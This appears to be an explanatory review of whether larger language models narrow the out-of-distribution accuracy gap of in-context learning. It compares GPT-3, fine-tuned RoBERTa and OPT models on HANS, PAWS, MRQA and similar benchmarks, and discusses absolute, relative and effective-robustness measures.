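# Does scale close the out-of-distribution gap of in-context learning in large language models?

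## In-context learning, distribution shift and how the gap is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. This stage, called pre-training, sets the model's weights (or parameters), the numbers that determine its output. A model's size or scale usually means how many weights it has.

There are two common ways to get a pre-trained model to do a particular task. In fine-tuning, developers collect labelled examples of the task and update the weights on them. In-context learning (ICL) leaves the weights as they are: the user writes a few worked examples into the prompt, adds a new input, and the model continues the text. Each worked input-output example is a demonstration, and the new input is the query. A short prompt for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, could look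 like this:

```
Two dogs are running along the beach. Question: There are animals on the beach. Yes or No? Yes
The museum closes at five on Sundays. Question: The museum is open on Sunday evenings. Yes or No? No
The actor was paid by the judge. Question: The actor paid the judge. Yes or No?
```

The first two lines are demonstrations and the third is the query. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar layout and counts an answer as correct when the model gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one. The right word here is No, since it was the judge who paid. But every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, so a model that relies on word overlap will answer Yes. The two demonstrations don't show that word overlap can give the wrong answer. Models often do worse on queries that differ in kind from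 their demonstrations, and the question is whether this drop is smaller for larger models.

### The expectation in the GPT-3 paper

The question goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit into the prompt (typically 10 to 100). Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy without demonstrations rose steadily with model size, and accuracy with many demonstrations rose faster. On a toy task of removing random symbols from a word, each extra demonstration helped the large models more than the small ones. Brown and colleagues read this as a sign that larger models learn better from the prompt, though they warned against treating the benchmark average as a rigorous measure.

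"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also criticizes fine-tuning. A training set usually contains shortcuts, surface features that predict the label in the examples but have nothing to do with the task. The paper argues that a model has more potential to exploit these spurious correlations when it is more expressive and its training data is narrower. Both conditions hold when a very large model is fine-tuned on one small dataset. A few demonstrations in a prompt should leave less room for learning an overly narrow distribution.

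Brown and colleagues did not test whether large models that work from demonstrations hold up well when the queries change. Their curves show accuracy, not how much accuracy a model loses under a shift, and they did not fine-tune GPT-3, so they could not compare ICL with fine-tuning at equal size. Their finding that scale improves ICL suggests that large models might hold up well, because ICL avoids narrow training. However, as they partly concede, a model can pick up a correlation that runs broadly through the pre-training corpus even if it sees no demonstrations. A handful of demonstrations can also contain a shortcut of its own.

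### Out of distribution with respect to what?

Queries are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the demonstrations or, for a fine-tuned model, the training examples. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source. A source is a joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, which splits into P(X), the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X), the rule that connects an input to its label. Most of the studies that bear on scale change P(X) and keep the rule, which is called covariate shift. For example, whether one sentence implies another does not depend on which dataset the pair came from. Mosbach and colleagues adopt this setting.

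A language model has also been trained on a pre-training corpus, so some authors use "out of distribution" for a task that differs from anything in that corpus. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way. In one of its tests, the model has to give the answer with its letters reversed, so that "positive" becomes "evitisop". The demonstrations and the query match perfectly, but the rule is new. Here, "OOD" always refers to a mismatch with the demonstrations or training examples, and a task that is new relative to pre-training is an "unfamiliar task". Either can occur without the other. For example, the query about the actor and the judge is OOD relative to its demonstrations, but any large corpus of English contains plenty of passive sentences.

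Brown and colleagues raised the second sense in their list of limitations. They could not tell whether GPT-3 learned tasks "from scratch" using its demonstrations or recognised tasks it had already learned, and they thought the answer varied by task. In their view, translation must come from pre-training, while unscrambling words or using a made-up word after one definition looked more like new learning.

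It is hard to establish that test data is unfamiliar to a model. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) points out that developers train general-purpose models on very large and relatively uncontrolled corpora. Nobody can normally test how such a model generalises to a new domain without further fine-tuning, because they would have to know which domains were new to it. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about the ordinary distinction between ID and OOD data. A natural-language dataset comes with a loose description of its task and no guarantee that its training and test items follow one rule, and some models may have seen public test items during pre-training (contamination). They therefore generate strings from an explicit artificial grammar. A string belongs to the language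 if the grammar gives it a probability above zero, which a parser can check. This makes the definitions precise, but the strings consist of meaningless symbols. The concerns remain for natural-language tests, and contamination matters for scale in particular: if larger models retain more leaked test material, part of any improvement with size could be memory.

### The kinds of shift

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) sorts shifts into domain changes, small perturbations of the text, and spurious correlations. In each case, it takes the demonstrations from the original data and the queries from the shifted data. Work on model size has relied on domain changes, spurious correlations, and another kind of shift from semantic parsing.

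A change of domain keeps the task the same but applies it to a different kind of text. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) uses SQuAD, a set of questions on Wikipedia passages, as ID data and 15 other question sets as OOD data, including questions on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and medical articles. These texts were not designed to make a model fail. In a hypothetical example, the demonstrations ask what year a bridge opened, based on an encyclopaedia article, and the query asks which part of a blender broke, based on a customer review.

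Challenge sets do have that design. They are test sets on which a tempting but wrong rule gives wrong answers. The best known for inference is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built around three wrong rules. They also counted how often MNLI, a standard training set for inference, supports or contradicts each rule:

| Wrong rule: the first sentence implies... | Pair on which it fails | MNLI examples in favour | MNLI examples against |
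|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete phrase in its parse tree (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

Training on MNLI therefore favors models that adopt the rules. HANS has 10,000 items per rule, made from templates, and the rule gives the right answer on half of them. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a Google model that was then state of the art. All four scored well on MNLI, and on HANS they were nearly always right where the rule worked. Where the rule failed, most accuracies were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT got none of the simplest cases right, which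 only swap the subject and object.

PAWS does the same for paraphrase identification, which means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, started from Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a collection of 400,000 pairs of user questions. Only about 1,000 of those pairs use exactly the same words, and 80% of these are paraphrases, so a model can do well enough on QQP by assuming that questions with the same words have the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues used a program to swap words within real sentences, kept the results that still read naturally, and asked five people to judge each pair. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After fine-tuning on QQP, BERT scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from QQP questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised the PAWS score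 to 85%, so the architecture could represent the distinction, but training on the original data had not required it.

Only 31.3% of the pairs in the QQP version are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores about 69%. The evaluation set has just 677 pairs, so any single score is uncertain by three to four points either way.

Compositional splits divide a dataset so that the test items combine known parts in ways the examples do not show. Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, give the example of a person who understands "green plate", "black plate" and "green vase", and therefore also understands "black vase". In their tests, the model translates text into a formal language. In the simplest dataset, the command "walk thrice" becomes WALK WALK WALK, and a split could show "walk thrice" and "jump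 twice" in the examples and keep "jump thrice" for the query. The model has to combine the known parts itself, even if the examples contain no misleading cue.

### Three measures of one gap

Accuracy on the OOD test alone is a poor measure of robustness, because a better model usually scores higher on every test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test but loses 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

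The simplest remedy is the absolute gap, ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, in percentage points. The relative gap, which Hosseini and colleagues use, is the share of ID accuracy that disappears:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{\text{ID} - \text{OOD}}{\text{ID}}$$

These can move in opposite directions as models grow. Take two invented models on a question-answering task:

| | ID | OOD | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
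|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 45 | 15 points | 25% |
| Large model | 90 | 72 | 18 points | 20% |

From the small model to the large one, the ID score rises by 30 points and the OOD score by 27, so the absolute gap widens. But the relative gap narrows, because the ID score grows by a factor of 1.5 and the OOD score by a factor of 1.6. The absolute gap matters more to someone who has to deal with the failures, since the shift now causes 18 extra errors per hundred queries, up from 15. The ratio is more useful for judging how much of a skill carries over. A study that reports only one of these measures cannot support an unqualified conclusion about whether scale helps.

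Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, asks something else: is the OOD score higher than one would expect from a model with this ID score? The expectation comes from a set of baseline models. Plot each one with its ID score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical, and the points tend to fall on a straight line once both scores go through the logit function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the line out explicitly. With scores as fractions, β(x) for the OOD score that the line predicts at ID score x, and w and b for the fitted slope and intercept:

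$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{OOD} - \beta(\text{ID})$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. Awadalla and colleagues applied the method to question answering, fitting the line to fully fine-tuned models, and found that models using in-context learning were above it.

For the two invented models the result depends entirely on the baseline. Let the line pass through the small model and vary its slope:

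| Slope w of the baseline | OOD score it predicts at 90 ID | Effective robustness of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | +5.3 points |
| 0.64 | 72.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 83.1 | −11.1 points |

A slope of 1 means that the shift divides the odds of a right answer by the same factor for every model. By that standard the large model does badly, because its odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, while the small model's fall only from 1.5 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1. The same answers from the same two models can therefore yield a wider gap, a narrower gap, or an effective robustness of either sign, depending on the measure used.

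The baseline must also suit the models being compared. Shi and colleagues compared image models with different training sets and found that whichever group had not trained on the ID data tended to look more robust. Its ID score was low for its general ability, so its predicted out-of-distribution score was too low as well. Models trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, seemed on average 3.9 points more robust than expected on a variant of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, when CIFAR-10 was the only ID test. Adding an ImageNet test to the prediction reduced the advantage to 0.6 points. Their experiments are all on images, but the problem looks at least as bad when a language model given a few SQuAD demonstrations is compared with a baseline fitted to models trained on all of SQuAD.

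Averages over many OOD tests can also hide a different result for the particular pair of training and test distributions one cares about. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes and found that larger models had higher average effective robustness in sentiment analysis. But when they trained the models on single sentences and tested them on whole film reviews, the larger models did better than the smaller ones on the sentences but not on the reviews, so effective robustness fell with size.

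### Scores at chance

A model that guesses on a balanced yes-or-no task scores 50 ID and 50 OOD, so its absolute and relative gaps are both zero even though it has learned nothing. Effective robustness can be misleading here. If the baseline of slope 0.64 held for such a task, it would predict 38.7 OOD for a model at 50 ID, and guessing would score about 11 points above that prediction. This complicates comparisons of model size because small models often perform at chance. A family of models can then show no gap at the small end and a gap in the middle, because only the middle models have above-chance accuracy that can fall under distribution shift.

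Scores near the floor also need careful interpretation. As Liu and colleagues note, a model that relies only on word overlap scores 50% on HANS as a whole, the same as random guessing, so only separate scores for the two labels can distinguish them. Where the labels are unbalanced, the baseline is the score a model would get by always giving the more common answer, which Mosbach and colleagues mark on both axes of their plots. The relative gap can mislead when accuracy is near zero, since a model that scores 2% ID and 1% OOD has lost half its accuracy but only one percentage point. Hosseini and colleagues excluded models with scores this low.

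### What it would take to close the gap

The absolute and relative gaps are both zero when the OOD score equals the ID score, but until then they can change differently with scale. The absolute gap shrinks if the OOD score gains more points than the ID score. The relative gap shrinks if the OOD score grows by a larger factor than the ID score, which is an easier condition to meet as long as the ID score is rising.

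An effective robustness of zero means that a model is on trend, not that its gap has closed. To close the gap, a model must rise from the baseline to the diagonal, where both scores are equal. For the large model above and a slope of 0.64, that would take 18 points. However, every rising baseline on the logit scale ends at 100% on both tests, so a model can also approach a gap of zero by moving along the line. With the same baseline, the absolute gap is 15 points at 60 ID, 19.5 at 80, 18 at 90 and under 7 at 99. Scale would first widen that gap and then close it, while effective robustness stayed at zero. Whether that counts as making models robust or only more accurate is partly a choice of words, but a paper should state which one it found.

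This assumes that a perfect system would score the same on both tests. Taori and colleagues had some evidence for this, since people do about equally well on ImageNet and on the main shifted version. But a medical article may be harder than an encyclopaedia entry, in which case part of the measured gap reflects difficulty, and greater robustness would not remove it unless the design cancels it out. Hosseini and colleagues do this by having each half of a dataset supply both the demonstrations and the queries in turn.

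## GPT-3-scale models compared with smaller fine-tuned models

Brown and colleagues argued that a few demonstrations should leave less room for shortcuts than fine-tuning does, but they didn't test this on shifted queries. Two years later, *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* compared GPT-3, given 8 or 16 demonstrations, with models of 123 to 354 million parameters fine-tuned on full training sets. GPT-3 lost much less accuracy under every shift tested. Part of this result is well supported, and part comes from how accuracy loss was measured. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in their pre-training data and in how they learn the task.

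### Five tests

MRQA is a reading-comprehension benchmark with six source datasets for training and six target datasets for testing, including medical articles, film plots and school textbooks. Answers are scored by F1, which gives partial credit for sharing some words with the right answer. AdvGLUE consists of standard classification tasks with text altered by automatic attacks and then filtered by people. In Contrast Sets, experts slightly edited each test item to change the right answer. HANS is the challenge set for MNLI, and PAWS is the challenge set for QQP. The baseline is RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text.

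| Test | RoBERTa, ID → OOD | Gap | GPT-3, ID → OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA | 81.6 → 62.1 | 19.5 | 79.8 → 77.2 | 2.6 |
| AdvGLUE | 91.7 → 51.7 | 40.0 | 84.2 → 69.3 | 14.9 |
| Contrast Sets (BoolQ) | 86.1 → 71.1 | 15.0 | 85.5 → 80.0 | 5.5 |
| MNLI → HANS | 89.1 → 77.1 | 12.0 | 77.6 → 75.3 | 2.3 |
| QQP → PAWS | 89.0 → 39.5 | 49.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 | 9.8 |

An absolute gap can be small because the OOD score is high or because the ID score is low. GPT-3's advantage over RoBERTa splits exactly into these two parts:

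| Test | GPT-3's gap is smaller by | Due to its lower ID score | Due to its higher OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA | 16.9 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| AdvGLUE | 25.1 | 7.5 | 17.6 |
| Contrast Sets (BoolQ) | 9.5 | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| MNLI → HANS | 9.7 | 11.5 | −1.8 |
| QQP → PAWS | 39.7 | 5.5 | 34.2 |

BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, is the clearest case. The two models start within a point of each other, so almost all of the advantage comes from a better score on the edited questions and is visible without a fitted baseline. The appendix has a similar comparison for film reviews, where BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2% after the experts' edits and GPT-3 fell only from 94.1% to 93.6%.

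The size of GPT-3's advantage on MRQA and AdvGLUE depends on the baseline. D-Net, a top system from the MRQA competition, averaged 84.1 on the source datasets and 69.7 on the target datasets, a gap of 14.4 points instead of 19.5. DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind as RoBERTa, had a gap of 30.8 points on AdvGLUE instead of 40.0. GPT-3 still did better than either, but its lead on AdvGLUE comes from three of the five tasks. On the altered versions of the other two, MNLI and QNLI, it lost more than 20 points and scored about the same as DeBERTa.

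### HANS and PAWS

GPT-3 was less accurate than RoBERTa on HANS. The gap between its MNLI and HANS accuracy is smaller only because it was also much worse at MNLI. The comparison is further distorted because MNLI has three labels (the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither) and HANS has two. A fine-tuned model that guessed at random would score 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, a gap of −17 points.

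The average also hides large differences between the three wrong rules that HANS tests. The appendix gives GPT-3's accuracy for each:

| Wrong rule | Where the rule gives the right answer | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 |

GPT-3 shows no sign of using the lexical overlap rule. On examples where the constituent rule gives the wrong answer, it scored below chance and 45 points lower than on examples where the rule gives the right answer. A gap of 2.3 points is hard to reconcile with this result. According to the paper, pre-training is the most likely source of these biases, a possibility that Brown and colleagues had partly conceded.

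In GPT-3's favor, however, it nearly matched RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS with a prompt that probably contained no counterexamples to the lexical overlap rule. RoBERTa's score owes a lot to such counterexamples in its training data. The BERT and RoBERTa figures for HANS and PAWS are identical to those in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), which counted 727 counterexamples among MNLI's 393,000 examples (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261). Tu and colleagues removed such high-overlap counterexamples step by step. By the time they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance on HANS, whereas removing the same number of random examples did no such harm. A random draw of 16 MNLI examples would contain one of the 727 only about 3% of the time.

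The baseline's score also depends on how long it is fine-tuned. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four. This raised the smaller BERT's HANS score to 62.5%, from 53.8% in earlier work, while its MNLI accuracy barely changed. GPT-3 would have compared better with a baseline trained for the usual number of passes.

GPT-3's advantage is largest on PAWS, and most of it is real. Always answering "not a paraphrase" gives a baseline of about 69%. RoBERTa scores only 39.5%, so it must be treating most pairs with the same words as paraphrases. GPT-3's 73.7% is too high for it to be doing the same. But this score is weaker evidence that GPT-3 can tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases, because it is only about five points above the baseline, on a test set of 677 pairs.

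### Other versions of GPT-3

"GPT-3" in these results means code-davinci-002, a later model that the paper also calls Codex or GPT 3.5. The paper used it because it was the most accurate on most datasets in preliminary runs. OpenAI has not published its size. The appendix repeats the QQP-to-PAWS test with two other versions whose sizes the paper does give (the relative gaps here follow from its scores):

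| Model | Demonstrations | QQP | PAWS | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 (6.7B) | 16 | 40.1 | 32.1 | 8.0 | 20% |
| text-davinci-001 (175B) | 16 | 72.4 | 42.4 | 30.0 | 41% |
| code-davinci-002 (size unpublished) | 16 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 | 12% |
| code-davinci-002 (size unpublished) | 4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | −2.3 | −3% |

The gap grows on both measures between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The smaller model, text-curie-001, had probably not learned the task at all, so its smaller gap doesn't mean that it is more robust. It scored 32% on PAWS, where always answering "paraphrase" would score about 31%. The 175-billion-parameter model did learn QQP to some extent, but most of what it learned did not carry over to PAWS. Its 42.4% on PAWS is practically the same as the 42.6% that Tu and colleagues got from a fine-tuned RoBERTa of about 123 million parameters.

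I find this the most informative comparison in the paper → 

it separates a size of 175 billion parameters from whatever else set code-davinci-002 apart. That size and a prompt full of demonstrations were not enough to beat a small fine-tuned model on PAWS. The later model scored 31 points higher, and its training data (which included more code) could explain this as well as its size could. The paper ran the other versions on only this one of the five tests, so nobody can tell from it whether text-davinci-001 would have kept the advantage on MRQA or BoolQ.

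The last two rows of the table show how much the prompt matters. With 4 demonstrations instead of 16, the same model did worse on QQP and better on PAWS, and its gap changed by 12 points, more than the difference between GPT-3 and RoBERTa on HANS.

### Demonstrations from the wrong source

For MRQA, the paper also tried prompts with eight demonstrations from each target dataset in place of the fixed prompt from the source datasets. The average on the target datasets was 77.2 F1 either way, though scores on individual datasets rose or fell by up to about four points. Results were similar for questions without a passage. Compared with demonstrations from the test dataset, demonstrations from Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, lowered GPT-3's score by 0.8 points on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and 2.1 points on HotpotQA.

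If matching demonstrations don't help, the mismatch can't explain GPT-3's 2.6-point gap on MRQA, and the target datasets are probably just a little harder for it. RoBERTa's 19.5-point gap must also partly reflect a difference in difficulty, but we can't tell how much because the paper doesn't report results for RoBERTa fine-tuned on the target datasets.

The paper suggests that demonstrations mostly specify the task and convey less about the kind of input. If so, GPT-3 depends very little on the source datasets, so it isn't really generalizing from them to the target datasets. A query that is OOD relative to the prompt may also be ordinary relative to the pre-training data. For a user, this is still a kind of robustness, but it gives no reason to expect the same robustness on an unfamiliar task, where the model would have to learn the rule from the demonstrations.

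### More than 350 question-answering models

Awadalla and colleagues used a single task, question answering, and many more models. They tested over 350, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest is from OPT, Meta's openly released model family. They did not include GPT-3.

For most models, the average score on the 15 other datasets followed a single line when plotted against the SQuAD score. Architecture made no difference among models fine-tuned in the same way, and two training methods designed to increase robustness didn't raise models above the line. Models that used ICL or answered with no demonstrations (zero-shot) were well above it, so they scored much higher on the other datasets than their SQuAD scores predicted.

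However, the ICL models scored lower on SQuAD. The model with the best SQuAD score led the best ICL model by more than 10 points there, and the two did about equally well on OOD data such as Reddit posts and medical articles. ICL had the smaller gap and the higher effective robustness, but switching to it would not have improved answers on the OOD data. Shi and colleagues' warning about baselines applies here too.

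The in-context learning runs were also rather limited. Awadalla and colleagues gave the models one or four demonstrations. They cut the passage in each demonstration to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the query's passage to 200, which must have removed some answers. They ran the 175-billion-parameter model only once per setting.

Some datasets don't fit this pattern. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, ICL and zero-shot models had no extra robustness, except for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT-175B, which suggests that size may matter for ICL under some shifts. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD, so a single straight line is a poor baseline there.

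Another experiment separates the effect of the adaptation method from that of model size. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-type models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. As the number of examples increased, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. Each model's parameter count stayed the same, so the amount of in-distribution training must account for the change. At least part of in-context learning's advantage may therefore come from how little SQuAD data the model sees.

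This doesn't carry over to every task. Liu and colleagues tested BERT and text-davinci-001 zero-shot on inference and sentiment analysis. The results lay on or below the line for BERT models they had fine-tuned with prompts, although the zero-shot models had seen no labelled ID data.

### Size among fine-tuned models

If size itself made models robust, one might expect to see it among fine-tuned models as well. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, looked for this effect with seven datasets and mostly mild, natural shifts. Pre-trained models lost much less than older kinds of network, but larger versions of BERT and ALBERT (a variant with fewer parameters) did not have smaller gaps than the small versions. These are some of the absolute gaps, where a negative number means a higher score on the OOD test:

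| Trained on → tested on | BERT-base (110M) | BERT-large (340M) | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews → whole reviews | 4.4 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Whole reviews → single sentences | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Similarity of headlines → of other news sentences | 17.1 | 24.7 | 15.8 |
| Questions on CNN articles → on Daily Mail articles | 6.6 | 7.4 | −0.7 |
| Questions on Daily Mail articles → on CNN articles | −3.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |

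The absolute gap from CNN to the Daily Mail is larger for BERT-large than for BERT-base, but the relative gap shrinks from about 12% to 11%. In the other direction, both models do better OOD than ID, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that the CNN questions are easier. Averaging the two directions removes that difference in difficulty and leaves a gap of about 1.5 points for each size of BERT. RoBERTa-large is similar in size to BERT-large but has smaller losses in every row except the last, where neither model loses anything. Hendrycks and colleagues point to RoBERTa's larger pre-training dataset.

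Awadalla and colleagues found no strong correlation between size and effective robustness when they compared BERT models with each other and GPT-2 models with each other, which holds the pre-training data and architecture constant. Liu and colleagues likewise found that larger BERT models were no more robust on average in natural language inference and question answering, though they were more robust in sentiment analysis.

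HANS is an exception. In Tu and colleagues' results, the gap between MNLI and HANS was 22.0 points for BERT-base and 14.8 for BERT-large, and the larger model was better on both tests. On PAWS, the same increase in size reduced the gap only from 54.7 to 51.2 points. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to the counterexamples in the training data. HANS items come from a few templates, so a few hundred counterexamples help a lot. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, and QQP has only 247 comparable counterexamples. On this account, a larger fine-tuned model makes better use of rare counterexamples, which would help little if the training data contained none.

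The models in these comparisons are small next to GPT-3. BERT-large is only three times the size of BERT-base, and the largest GPT-2 has fewer than two billion parameters. A benefit that appears only at tens of billions of parameters would not show up in these comparisons.

### What changes along with size

Mosbach and colleagues criticize both *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* and the work by Awadalla and colleagues for comparing ICL in large models with fine-tuning in much smaller ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is about 500 times the size of RoBERTa-large. A smaller out-of-distribution gap could therefore come from ICL, model size, or both. When Mosbach and colleagues compared the two methods in OPT models of equal size, fine-tuning often generalized as well as ICL or better.

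The pre-training data also differs, as does the number of labelled examples, which is 16 for GPT-3 and 393,000 for the models fine-tuned on MNLI. Separating the effect of size from that of method would require at least a large fine-tuned model and a small model that uses ICL. The appendix of *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* has something like that small model in text-curie-001, but it couldn't do the task, so there is no meaningful gap to compare. The paper's limitations section leaves open whether GPT-3's small gap comes from prompting, the training data, the training objective or the architecture.

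The objection doesn't affect the practical finding. In 2022, someone choosing between code-davinci-002 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa for edited questions or PAWS-like pairs had good reason to choose code-davinci-002. But the objection removes most of the support for attributing that finding to scale.

### Comparisons on newer models

All of these models are now several generations old, and more recent work mostly compares fine-tuning and ICL on the same model. Ghosh and colleagues did this with artificial languages, using models of various sizes and families. Fine-tuning outperformed ICL on ID strings for most models, but the two methods did about equally well on strings from increasingly distant languages. Fine-tuning therefore had a larger gap between ID and OOD performance, though its OOD performance was no worse, much as in the question-answering results of 2022. Fine-tuned models of different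 sizes and families also reached similar proficiency in the language, so size made little difference to fine-tuning.

Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, report results more favourable to ICL. They gave large pre-trained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that ICL generalized more flexibly overall. There were exceptions, such as reversals (using a relation in the opposite direction to the one stated), which fine-tuned models could manage when the fact was part of a larger structure of knowledge. Lampinen and Chaudhry also propose improving fine-tuning by adding inferences that a model makes in context to its training data. They tested whether models could draw new conclusions from given facts, whereas Ghosh and colleagues ask whether a string fits a grammar, so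 both results can be right. Both studies compare learning methods within a model, so a larger advantage for ICL would not by itself show that the advantage grows with model size.

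## One model family at several sizes: when only the largest model generalises

Testing whether size itself matters requires models that share training data and design but differ in size. Mosbach and colleagues compared seven such models from the OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. When the demonstrations came from MNLI and the queries from HANS, only the 30B model did well, and only in 4 of 10 runs.

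The evidence for a sharp threshold effect is rather weak, although this looks like one because the ability appears only in the largest model tested. But the paper's tables support the finding that the gap in this family widened with model size before it narrowed, which bears more directly on the question of scale.

### Sixteen demonstrations, ten draws

For the inference task, Mosbach and colleagues took demonstrations from MNLI or from RTE, an older dataset with two labels. They dropped the MNLI pairs in which the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so that MNLI, RTE and HANS all had two labels. This avoids the label mismatch that distorted GPT-3's HANS result. They used only the lexical overlap part of HANS because the other parts had shown similar trends in preliminary runs. For the paraphrase task, the demonstrations came from QQP and the shifted queries from PAWS.

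Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, half for each label. OPT models can read only 2,048 tokens at once, and 32 RTE examples exceed that. Since ICL is sensitive to the choice and order of demonstrations, the team drew ten sets and tried them with three prompt patterns (two for paraphrases). The minimal pattern is the two sentences and a question mark. The other two spell out the question, one ending in "Yes or No?" as in the GPT-3 paper and the other in "True or False?"

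These are the 30B model's mean scores, with its best run in brackets:

| Demonstrations → shifted queries | ID | OOD | Always giving the more common answer (ID / OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI → HANS | 71.4 (74.9) | 56.7 (72.3) | 51.2 / 50.0 |
| RTE → HANS | 61.7 (66.8) | 60.5 (65.4) | 52.7 / 50.0 |
| QQP → PAWS | 42.0 (63.1) | 49.8 (53.3) | 63.2 / 71.8 |

The QQP row doesn't measure robustness, because the model had not learned the task. Most of the smaller models did no better than always giving the more common answer either. Mosbach and colleagues suspect that OPT-30B is too small, since GPT-3 scored 83.5% on QQP. But that score is from code-davinci-002, whose size OpenAI has not published.

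With MNLI demonstrations, the model generalized to HANS either fairly well or hardly at all, depending on which 16 examples it saw, so the mean of 56.7% does not describe a typical run. If six runs were at chance, the other four must have averaged about 67%.

With RTE demonstrations, the ID and OOD scores mostly overlapped. The gap was 1.2 points (2% of the ID score), compared with 14.7 points (21%) for the same model and test set with MNLI demonstrations. Most of this difference arose because the model was worse at RTE than at MNLI, which made the ID score 9.7 points lower. The HANS score was only 3.8 points higher, so the smaller gap does not indicate much better generalization.

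### The gap at every size

Mosbach and colleagues give mean scores only for the 30B model, but their tables of differences between fine-tuning and ICL for every pair of model sizes let us work out the other means to within about a point. They don't specify in the captions which method is subtracted from which. The entries only make sense as fine-tuning minus ICL, since the reverse would mean that the 125M model with ICL beats the large fine-tuned models on HANS. On this reading, the smallest models score 50% on HANS and 53% on RTE, the same as always giving one answer.

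| OPT model | MNLI | HANS | Gap | RTE | HANS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 53 | 50 | 3 | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| 350M | 55 | 50 | 5 | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| 1.3B | 62 | 50 | 12 | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| 2.7B | 59 | 50 | 9 | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| 6.7B | 66 | 51 | 15 | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| 13B | 73 | 53 | 20 | 62 | 53 | 9 |
| 30B | 71.4 | 56.7 | 14.7 | 61.7 | 60.5 | 1.2 |

With MNLI demonstrations, the gap grows from 3 points to 20 as the larger models get better at the task, because almost none of the improvement carries over to HANS. Apart from a dip at 2.7B, the gap shrinks only between 13B and 30B. The relative gap follows the same pattern, rising from about 6% at 125M to 27% at 13B, then falling to 21% at 30B. Without the 30B model, scale would appear to widen the gap.

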